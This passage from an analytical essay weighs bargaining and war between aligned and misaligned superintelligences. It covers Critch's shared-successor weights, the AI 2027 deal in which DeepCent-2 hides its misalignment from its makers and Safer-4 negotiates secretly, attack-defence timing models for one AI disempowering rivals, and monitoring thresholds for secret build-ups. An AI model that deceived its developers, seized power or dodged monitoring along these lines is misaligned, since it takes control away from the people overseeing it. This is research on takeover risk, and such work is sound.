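These motives would have to be very strong to leave the aligned side with a small share. If it had a 90% chance of winning, the risk-neutral formula would always give it at least half, however destructive the war. For its share to fall to 25% when a war would destroy 20% of resources, the aligned side would have to consider the deaths worse than losing all of space. Some people would agree with that valuation, but an AI known to hold it would be easy to blackmail.

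### One AI with several owners

Two AIs could build a successor that serves them both, rather than divide resources between themselves. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how such a machine should act when its owners have different goals and beliefs. Critch had nations and companies in mind and hoped joint ownership would give them an alternative to an arms race, but the mathematics applies equally to AIs.

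The goal of the analysis is to find Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. If the owners agree about the facts, the machine can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, such as 18 for one owner and 82 for the other. If they disagree about the facts, fixed weights can leave both worse off than they need to be.

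In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

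Both therefore prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed weights cannot follow it. If the weights are roughly equal, the robot halves the cake, and if they are very unequal, it favours the same person whatever the cake's colour. A Pareto-optimal robot instead updates the weights after each observation, multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with ½ each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice's wishes now count nine times as much as Bob's.

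Control shifts towards the owner whose predictions prove right. The owners accept this in advance because, like people making a bet, each expects to win. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to two people betting on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, when the year affects them only by deciding who gets the money.

Small differences in forecasting accuracy can add up to large changes in each AI's weight. Suppose an aligned AI starts with a weight of 10% and its misaligned partner with 90%, and their successor then makes ten observations. If the aligned AI had given each observation a probability of 60% and its partner had given each 40%, the aligned AI's weight rises to about 86%. If these probabilities were reversed, its weight would fall to about 0.2%. An aligned AI that had to adopt its human owners' mistaken beliefs could lose nearly all its influence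 in this way.

A merger can therefore turn a secure minority stake back into a gamble, though risk aversion limits this effect. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of the colour, each would value the bet at 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 from halving the cake. The robot's weights would still shift to 60 and 40, but it would halve the cake.

The weights might also barely need to move. Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind, but two superintelligences that had shared all their evidence might agree about almost everything.

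Pareto-optimality also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that served one owner and ignored the other would be Pareto-optimal too, because helping the second owner would make the first worse off. The owners would still have to bargain over the weights from their disagreement points. Critch notes that an owner might exaggerate how well it could do alone to get a higher weight, or give up some control in return for information the other side had.

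### The deal in AI 2027

The best-known story of a deal between an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence comes from the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In "slowdown", one of its two endings, an American company shuts down a misaligned AI and develops an aligned one, Safer-4. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned but has convinced its makers that it is aligned.

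In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 in July 2028 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants to gather power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The scenario doesn't give exact percentages. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, and it agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for "an extra few percent of resources".

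Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their deal. They hide the deal behind a public peace treaty between the United States and China, under which both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the public treaty. Once Consensus-1 is strong enough to stop either side from breaking the deal, the world is unipolar.

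The bargain broadly matches Nash's solution. The stronger side gets more, but both gain because they care about different places. The story also raises the question of whose interests an aligned AI serves. Safer-4 plans to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies", and it bargains over China's future without anyone in China knowing.

None of this is evidence that such a deal would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they wrote this ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so the task partly presupposed a successful deal. They call the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation, and consider its alignment assumptions optimistic. The AI Futures Project's later scenario ends with a similar deal, but its author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so it offers little independent support. According to Rodriguez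 and Cox, the team's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead has the United States and China themselves agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

### What the calculations take for granted

Nash assumed that the two parties are equally skilled at bargaining. Mohseni uses a version of the solution that drops this assumption and gives more weight to the gains of the party with more bargaining power, which could come from patience, speed or an ability to make firm commitments. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and the aligned AI has a 10% chance of winning, any share for it between 8% and 28% is better than war for both sides. With equal skill, it would get 18%, the midpoint. If it could capture only a quarter of the 20% saved by avoiding war, it would get 13%. An aligned AI that had to consult people before each offer might well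 have that little bargaining power.

The calculations also assume that the AIs can divide what they are bargaining over. Matter and energy are easy to divide, but control of a single enforcer may not be. Nash allowed for this by letting the parties agree on a lottery. In the same example, the aligned AI could accept an 18% chance of getting everything instead of a guaranteed 18% share. People would then face an 82% chance of having no ally with any power.

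Finally, both sides have to know how strong they are and what the other wants. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of resources, and each AI has its own estimate of its chance of winning. Some division satisfies both only if the two estimates add up to less than 125%. They can still agree if the aligned AI puts its chance at 20% and the misaligned one puts its own at 90%. But if the aligned AI's estimate is 40%, it demands at least 32% of the original resources and the misaligned one demands at least 72%, which together exceed 100%.

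## Whether bargains would hold or one AI would attack

A deal between AIs protects people only while it lasts. A world can begin with several superintelligences and end with one if the first AI disables the others before they are ready, or if one grows stronger and breaks its promises.

### Why rational parties fight

War destroys resources, so some deal is always better for both sides than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that rational parties may still fight if each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also fight if both prefer a deal to war but one of them would later gain by breaking it, which is called a commitment problem.

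Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between AIs and people, and much of the argument also applies between two AIs. An AI's chance of winning a war can't be calculated from its test scores, no two AIs have ever fought one, and trained AIs can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Some difficulties arise only with people, who may be overconfident and may analyse evidence differently from machines. Two AIs built by similar methods might judge their chances more alike. But they would still have reasons to bluff. They would also have reasons to hide real strengths, because an AI that proved it could break into its rival's computers would show the rival what to fix.

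Commitment problems can cause war even when nobody hides anything. Goldstein considers two rounds of bargaining. Whoever wins a war in the first round also controls the second, but if the parties make a deal instead, they bargain again in the second round, when their relative strength may have changed.

Suppose two AIs divide one unit of resources in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round would destroy 20% of the resources in both rounds. An AI with a 90% chance of winning in the first round expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units from war. If its chance will fall to 10% by the second round, the Nash split will then give it only 0.18 units. Even if its rival hands over everything in the first round, peace is worth only 1.18 units to it, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 50%, peace can be worth up to 1.5 units, so the two can still reach a deal.

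Gradual shifts in power are therefore less dangerous than sudden ones, a point Goldstein takes from Fearon's later work. AI progress could bring sudden shifts, because new abilities can appear abruptly and AIs may speed up their own improvement. An aligned AI might also strike first, since it would face the same calculation if it were ahead but saw a misaligned rival catching up.

Some deals change the balance of power by themselves. Goldstein's examples are land with military value, such as the Golan Heights, and an AI's right to improve itself. Computing power poses the same problem between AIs, because any share an AI receives also helps it seize the rest. Distant galaxies would be safer to divide, because nobody could use them in a war for a long time.

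### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two AIs might agree on how strong each of them is, trust each other's promises and still fail to reach a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that neither alignment nor superhuman bargaining skill would rule this out. Many ways of dividing what they are competing for may leave both AIs better off than war would, but the AIs may use different rules to choose among them.

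In the previous section's example, the aligned AI has a 10% chance of winning a war, and any share for it between 8% and 28% is better than war for both sides. If the aligned AI follows Nash's solution, it asks for 18%. If its rival thinks resources should be divided in proportion to strength, the rival asks for 90%. These demands add up to 108%, so the two AIs fight unless one gives way.

An AI might refuse to give way because it has committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. Training could produce such a commitment by accident, or an AI could copy it from people. AIs could also differ in their prior beliefs, which they hold before seeing any evidence, so one might make a threat that it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

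The Center on Long-Term Risk offers some evidence from experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers were typically 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies. Separately developed AIs might similarly learn different ideas of fairness. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but distrust of strangers could explain that, rather than different ideas of fairness.

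The AIs could try to agree on a rule first, but each rule would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. They could still avoid war. In the example, any compromise that gives the aligned AI between 10% and 18% would be better for both than war, and two flexible AIs would presumably find one. The danger of war is greatest if their training or their developers have already fixed their demands.

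Similar failures could make a war worse once it began. In Goldstein's model, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

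People often coordinate on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, so a rule against attacking cities might not protect both sides equally. Human bystanders depend on such rules, so they could be at greater risk.

### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set bargaining aside and ask when the first AI could simply win. Their lag-attack-defence model has four quantities, all measured in time:

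- Takeoff time (TT) is how long a new AI needs to start pursuing its goals on its own and become able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first AI the second begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence and fails against a rival that has one. The first AI can attack at time TT + AT, and the second has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first AI wins if

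AT < LT + DT.

The second AI therefore has to prepare a defence faster than the first prepares an attack, because it starts later. The second AI loses if either its lag or the time it needs to prepare a defence is longer than the time the first needs to prepare an attack, however short the other is.

The three times can be ordered in six ways, and the first AI is certain to win in four of them. The table shows the probabilities that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign in an example where the lag probably lasts months and an attack or a defence probably takes days.

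| Order, longest first | Result | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | The first AI wins | 70% |
| Lag, defence, attack | The first AI wins | 20% |
| Defence, attack, lag | The first AI wins | 1% |
| Defence, lag, attack | The first AI wins | 1% |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 4% |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 4% |

The first four rows add up to 92%. This is a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome, because the first AI may also win when the attack takes longest. For example, if an attack takes ten days and the lag is six days, a defence that takes five days is ready one day too late, but a defence that takes three days is ready one day early. The 92% only illustrates the method, and it results mostly from the assumption that the lag is much longer than an attack.

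The model can also be used with a range of values for each time. In one example, all three times follow normal distributions (bell curves). The lag averages 15 days with a standard deviation of 3, an attack averages 30 days with a standard deviation of 3, and a defence averages 3 days with a standard deviation of 1. The first AI wins if lag plus defence minus attack is above zero. This quantity averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, so the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of winning.

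This confident answer depends on narrow ranges. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days, the first AI's chance of winning would rise to about 22%. Nobody can currently predict to within a few days how long a superintelligence would need for an attack, so estimates near 0% or 100% are suspect.

### When attacking is worth it

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a more realistic version of the model, the first AI attacks if

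P × u(victory) + (1 − P) × u(failure) > u(no attack),

where P is its own estimate of its chance of success and u is the utility it assigns to each result. Suppose that it values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If a failed attack is worth 40, it attacks whenever P is above about 17%. If failure is worth 0, P has to be above 50%, and if failure is worth −100, above 75%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, because leaving a rival alone means accepting interference and the risk that it will later catch up and attack. The second AI should nearly always defend itself, because losing with an unfinished defence is no worse than losing with none. It could also attack, but if the leader is building a defence, the attack would succeed only if the leader's lead time plus the time needed to attack is less than the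 time needed to build the defence (LT + AT < DT). The leader might also strike first.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rival has less reason to attack. Suppose that it values victory at 100, coexistence at 50, and a defeat or failed attack at 0. Against a rival that is preparing a defence, an attack has an 80% chance of success if the attacker is ahead and no chance if it is behind. An AI that knows it is ahead expects 80 from attacking, which is more than the 50 from coexistence, so it attacks. An AI with only an even chance of being ahead expects 40 from attacking, so it prefers to defend.

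But this restraint depends on what each AI expects the other to do. If the uncertain AI thinks its rival is about to attack, attacking is worth 50 to it, because half the time it is ahead and hits a rival with no defence. Defending is worth only 30, because when it is behind it has a 20% chance of being ready in time. Uncertainty about who leads can therefore support peace only when the AIs already expect peace.

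In the model, having more AIs also favours defence. Each AI faces more possible attackers, so defence becomes more valuable. An attacker also has to divide its resources between more targets and beat every one of them to rule alone. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals, it would beat them all only 39% of the time. However, if all nine ran similar software, one flaw might let the attacker defeat them all, and its chance of doing so would stay close to 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think more varied AIs would be harder to conquer.

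### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, and they defend this assumption with Fearon's two causes of war. If the second AI gives up resources in exchange for peace, the first becomes stronger and can still attack. A surprise attack on an undefended rival might also destroy very little, so peace would save little for the AIs to share. If an attack would destroy nothing and had a 92% chance of winning everything, a risk-neutral leading AI would refuse any share below 92%.

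They allow an exception for AIs designed to tell the truth and keep their promises, so it could matter whether the leading AI is aligned. A misaligned AI that was behind might safely make a deal with an aligned leader known for honesty, but an aligned AI that was behind could not rely on a misaligned leader's promises.

The model also has only one round. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is reasonable if the first encounter settles who survives. Repeated encounters would let AIs punish broken promises, but an AI that doesn't survive the first encounter can't punish the other for breaking one.

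The assumption that attacks either certainly succeed or certainly fail is easier to relax. Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which turn the resources of each side into its chance of winning. One common form depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, A and B:

A's chance of winning = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ),

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. If strength doubles every four months and the second AI is four months behind, the leader is always twice as strong. Its chance of winning is 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. A four-month lead therefore gives an advantage without guaranteeing victory.

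Other contest functions depend on the difference in strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises. That holds for difference functions but not always for ratio functions. If each AI gains one unit of strength a month and one is four months behind, a ratio function with m at 1 gives the leader a 60% chance when the leader is twelve months old but only 51% at a hundred months. A leader has a reason to attack early if its chance of winning is falling, and to break its promises later if that chance is rising.

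Once strength affects the odds, the speed of takeoff also matters, whereas in the simple model only the length of the lead does. In an example from Bostrom, an AI takes nine months after reaching human level to start driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it would become a strong superintelligence three months before its rival started driving most of its own improvement.

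### How long the lag is now

Leading developers' public models are so close in ability that which one is ahead depends on the test. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, in which OpenAI's Sol led the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Vals Index, which covers more practical tasks. If superintelligences were this closely matched, they might not know which of them was ahead.

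Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on powerful enough hardware, show how quickly other organisations can follow. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared each major open-weight release with the earliest public closed model that had scored at least as well. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most were two to six months behind at release. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

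Other estimates are similar. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But the lag may be longer on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones.

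Having access to a model also doesn't guarantee the ability to use it at scale. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that the software company Mozilla lists a setup for running it with at least 64 specialised chips. All these comparisons use public models, so they miss any lead that developers have in unreleased ones.

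A four-month lag is short for an industry but could be very long for a war between superintelligences. In the simple model, if the second AI is 120 days behind and its defence takes ten days, it survives only if an attack takes more than 130 days. A two-week attack would still succeed if the lag were only one month. Close competition therefore makes a multipolar outcome likely only if attacks are slow, defences are ready in advance, or the leader chooses not to attack.

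### Whether attack or defence is ahead

Cybersecurity offers the best current evidence on attack and defence times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, because each side finds only a few flaws and the defender probably misses the ones the attacker finds. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

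For example, suppose a system has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability f. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender misses, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − f(1 − f))¹⁰. This is 61% when f is 0.1 and 94% when f is 0.5, but only about 10% when f is 0.99. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

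Recent evidence suggests that attackers can now move faster than defenders can deliver repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report of October 29, 2026, on the browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before the updates reach users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the theoretical model's terms, the attack time was shorter than the defence time, even though the defender had already found the flaw.

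AI also helps defenders, but safety restrictions can slow them down. When hackers attacked the AI company Hugging Face, leading closed models refused its requests for help because of restrictions meant to prevent misuse. @IT reports that the company then defended itself with an open-weight GLM model. An aligned AI under similar restrictions could take longer to defend itself than a misaligned rival would.

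The Firefox case concerns software written by people and updated slowly on users' machines. A superintelligence might rewrite its own systems, install fixes immediately and keep copies in many places. It might also face attacks on its power supply or data centres, and there is no comparable evidence about those attacks. So the case shows that attackers can have the advantage now, but not that they would keep it.

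Developers could give an AI a head start on defence by fixing its flaws before it exists. Limiting all AIs' access to computing power could also help, because it would slow attacks without lengthening the lag before defensive work begins. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attack succeeds one day before the defence is ready. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126.

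### Making promises binding

Verification could reduce both of Fearon's problems. If two AIs could inspect each other's computers and weapons, they would disagree less about who would win, and neither could secretly prepare to break a deal.

How much monitoring an AI needs depends on what it has to lose. Suppose an AI that secretly builds up strength wins everything if it goes unnoticed and loses everything if it is caught. An AI with 82% of resources then keeps the deal if the chance of detection is above 18%, but an AI with 18% keeps it only if the chance is above 82%. The weaker AI has less to lose, so it needs closer monitoring unless it is honest by design. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond.

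Verification conflicts with a proposal by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein to give AIs less information about their rivals so that the AIs are less confident of winning. They point out that their advice assumes AIs can't bargain. If AIs can, secrecy may make a deal harder to reach. Developers would need to know whether AIs can bargain before deciding whether to share information or hide it.

A jointly built enforcer, like the one in *AI 2027*, could hold both AIs to a bargain once it was stronger than either. Until then, either AI could seize the unfinished enforcer or attack to stop the project. Building it in small steps, with both sides giving up power at the same rate, would avoid sudden shifts in the balance of power. Both AIs would also need to check that the enforcer had no hidden loyalty.

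Penalties for failed attacks could deter an AI even without a formal agreement. The victim could refuse to trade with the attacker or strike back, and other AIs could join in, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the penalties to grow with the number of AIs. These penalties don't deter an attacker that is sure it can disable everyone. A hidden backup that could retaliate after a defeat would be a stronger deterrent, because even a successful attacker would be harmed. But the backup could also start a war by mistake, and its weapons might kill people.

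Developers could act before their AIs can bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they either train their AIs to bargain in compatible ways or build one AI together. Developers may find this easier than their AIs would, because the developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them and can focus on avoiding disaster.

Still, an agreement isn't guaranteed. If one developer chooses its AI's bargaining rules first, the others may adapt to them, but in a close race each might commit to its own rules before seeing the others'. A developer that releases many versions might also hold out for better terms. And if the developers made their AIs compatible by making them more alike, the AIs would be more likely to share an alignment failure.

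### Combining the two outcomes

The chance of a takeover can be combined with the results of bargaining. Let q be the chance that a world with several AIs collapses into one in which a single winner takes everything. Then

expected share = q × (chance the winner is aligned) + (1 − q) × (bargained share).

A jointly built enforcer belongs in the second part of the formula, because it divides resources as the AIs agreed. q covers the whole future, so it includes any yearly risk of collapse. The formula leaves out wars that destroy every AI. If a takeover destroys some resources, the first part shrinks in proportion.

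Suppose there is one aligned AI and one misaligned AI, and the aligned one has a 10% chance of winning if one AI takes over. If bargaining works, it gets the 18% share from the earlier example. If q, the chance of a takeover, is 0.6, the aligned AI's expected share is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 13.2%, or 12% if a takeover destroys a fifth of all resources. The table leaves out such losses and assumes that humanity survives if the aligned AI either wins or keeps its 18%.

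| Chance of collapse to one AI (q) | Expected share | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 15.6% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 13.2% | 46% |
| 0.92 | 10.6% | 17% |

As q rises from 0 to 0.92, the expected share of resources under aligned control falls by about two-fifths, while the survival probability falls by more than four-fifths. So if a modest share is enough to protect people, keeping the peace matters much more for survival than for the expected share.

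The value of q doesn't affect the expected share if alignment is unrelated to strength, both sides are risk-neutral, and fighting destroys no resources. Bargaining then gives aligned AIs an average share of p, as in the previous section, and the winner of a takeover is also aligned with probability p. But q does matter if alignment work slows developers down. If the winner had only a 5% chance of being aligned while bargaining gave aligned AIs 10% on average, each increase of ten percentage points in q would lower the expected share by half a percentage point.

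## How human attitudes to risk change the preferred future

Two people who agree about alignment, bargaining and war can still prefer different futures, because one may be more willing to gamble. In a simplified version of the choice, humanity with one AI has a probability p of getting the whole universe and otherwise gets nothing. With several AIs, humanity is certain to get a fraction p of the universe unless a war destroys everything, which happens with probability d. In reality the share would be less certain, because the AIs might all turn out misaligned. The numbers below are illustrative.

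### How much danger of war is acceptable

A risk-neutral person values each future at its average share, which is p with one AI and (1 − d)p with several. They therefore prefer one AI whenever d is above zero, even if war is very unlikely.

Now suppose that a person values a share x at xᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The lower a is, the faster the value of extra resources falls. One AI is still worth p, because the whole universe has a value of 1. Several AIs are worth (1 − d)pᵃ, so they are better if

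d < 1 − p¹⁻ᵃ.

If p is 0.1 and a is 0.5 (square-root utility), several AIs are better as long as the chance of war is below about 68%. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of war for other values. The last row is for someone who cares only that humanity has a secure share, whatever its size.

| How the person values a share | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size (a = 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
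| a = 0.9 | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| a = 0.5 | 68% | 29% | 5% |
| a = 0.25 | 82% | 41% | 8% |
| Any share is enough | 90% | 50% | 10% |

If alignment is unlikely, even a slight departure from risk neutrality matters. A person with a = 0.9 values resources almost in proportion to their amount, yet would accept a 21% chance of war to avoid gambling on one AI when p is 0.1. If alignment is likely, one AI already offers a good chance of getting everything, so even a cautious person should accept only a small chance of war to avoid that gamble.

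These figures cover the whole future, so any yearly risk would have to fall over time. At a constant 1% a year, the total risk would pass 68% after about 115 years.

The minimum share of all resources that a person thinks humanity needs can reverse their preference. When p is 0.1, a person who thinks humanity needs 9% would accept almost a 90% chance of war to have several AIs, while a person who thinks it needs 11% would prefer one AI even if war were impossible.

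### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

People can also be cautious even when they value each extra resource as much as the last. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers such caution rational. One example is a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally but prefers seeing 49 for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

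The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. It adds a function, r, that turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. For a gamble with three possible utilities, from the worst, u₁, to the best, u₃, the value is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(x), the weight given to the chance x of getting it. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 10% chance of an improvement counts as only 1%, so the person is cautious.

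Suppose someone values resources in proportion to their amount and has r(x) = x². With p at 0.1, one AI is worth 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, and several are worth (1 − d)² × 0.1. Several AIs are better if d is below about 68%, the same limit as for square-root utility. In this choice, a weighting of r(x) = xᵏ always gives the same limit as a utility curve with a = 1/k. Pettigrew describes a person with k at 1.5 as only moderately risk-averse. Such a person would accept up to a 54% chance of war.

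As with the coin toss, the two attitudes lead to different choices once something is secure. If humanity already held half of the universe safely and the choice concerned only the other half, the person with square-root utility would accept at most a 15% chance of war, while the person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would still accept up to 68%.

Something similar follows if other civilisations exist. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that if extra happiness is worth less as the total grows, alien happiness counts towards that total too. Humanity's whole future might then add only a little to a very large sum, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small range. Someone who reasoned this way would choose almost as if they were risk-neutral and prefer one AI even if the danger of war were small. But adding a fixed amount of alien happiness wouldn't change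 the choice of someone who followed Buchak's theory.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight. Pettigrew argues that a moral theory can tell people which outcomes are best without telling them how to choose when they are unsure what will happen. Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who take many independent gambles will usually end up with more if they choose the options with the best average outcome, but this reply is weaker here because humanity would probably make this choice only once.

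### Is ten times as much ten times as good?

The right utility curve for humanity depends partly on what people want resources for. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should value the last galaxy as much as the first, since each could hold as many people. To that person, a tenth of the universe would be worth only a tenth as much as all of it, and one AI would be better at any positive d.

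Most human wants could be met with far less. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live as they like, with little suffering and no war. They wouldn't exchange it for a 0.1% chance of any better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Such a society could fit into a few of the roughly 10²² star systems that humanity might reach. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* similarly predicts that most people will have little use for extra resources on this scale, so humanity could give misaligned AIs a great deal while giving up little that people want.

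*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* poses the same question with a 10% chance of something better. Anyone who would still choose the common-sense utopia should also prefer several AIs when p is 0.1 and war is unlikely, if people could defend their share. The essay defines one future as twice as good as another if an even gamble between it and extinction is as good as the other for sure. By this definition, a person who chooses the utopia must think the best possible future is less than ten times as good. But they might think it is vastly better and still be unwilling to risk extinction, an attitude that Buchak's theory describes.

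Economists have studied a related trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction. In the main example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on γ, a measure of how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. People should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the value of consumption has an upper limit, and people should accept only a 4% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also found that people should tolerate very little risk of extinction when γ is above 1, however fast the economy would grow.

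Jones's utility curves strongly favour several AIs when applied to this choice. Suppose that controlling the universe would let people consume 10²² times as much as they do now. At γ = 1, a tenth of that would be worth about 96% as much as all of it, so people should accept almost a 90% chance of war when p is 0.1. At γ = 2, a tenth would be practically as good as all of it. However, these curves describe what people want for themselves, not the value of creating more people.

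Jones found one important exception. People should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people alive now. This may be a reason to build superintelligence, but not to prefer having only one, since aligned AIs with a tenth of the universe could presumably develop the same medicines as an AI with all of it.

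### People who want both

Many people care about a good life on Earth and, to some extent, the rest of the universe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the argument that people's selfish wants are quickly satisfied but their moral aims are not, so very rich people would devote nearly all their extra resources to those aims. The evidence for this is weak so far, since billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as wanting to own galaxies or to live as many happy copies of oneself.

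A simple formula can represent a person with both kinds of wants. Wants that any secure share would satisfy get weight w, and the size of the share gets weight 1 − w. If d is the chance of war, one AI is worth p and several are worth (1 − d)(w + (1 − w)p). With p at 0.1, a person with w at 0.5 would accept up to an 82% chance of war. The limit is 47% if w is 0.1 and 8% if w is 0.01. So even a person who cares mostly about the size of the share may prefer several AIs.

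The same formula can represent someone who is unsure which moral view is right, but the result then depends on how they compare the views. Suppose they think two views are equally likely, one on which value is proportional to resources and one on which a small share of resources is enough. If they treat the best possible future as equally good on both views, w is 0.5. If they treat one flourishing star system as equally good on both, the whole universe is about 10²² times better than one star system on the proportional view, so w is practically zero and they should prefer one AI unless war is almost impossible. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to put moral views on a common scale and notes that philosophers don't agree on which is correct.

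People with mixed wants need a secure minimum more than they need several AIs. For them, a guaranteed 1% of the universe plus a 9.1% chance of the other 99% would be as good as a guaranteed 10%, because both give the same expected share and secure their basic wants. A single AI that always left people a small reserve could provide this without danger of war. But nobody could force a misaligned AI to respect the reserve.

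Getting resources doesn't guarantee using them well. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that on most plausible moral views, most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures. Even an aligned AI with the whole universe might miss that range if it served ordinary human wants. For someone who holds such a moral view, p should be the chance that an AI pursues the right goals, which could be far lower than the chance that it keeps people safe and happy.

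### Whose caution should count

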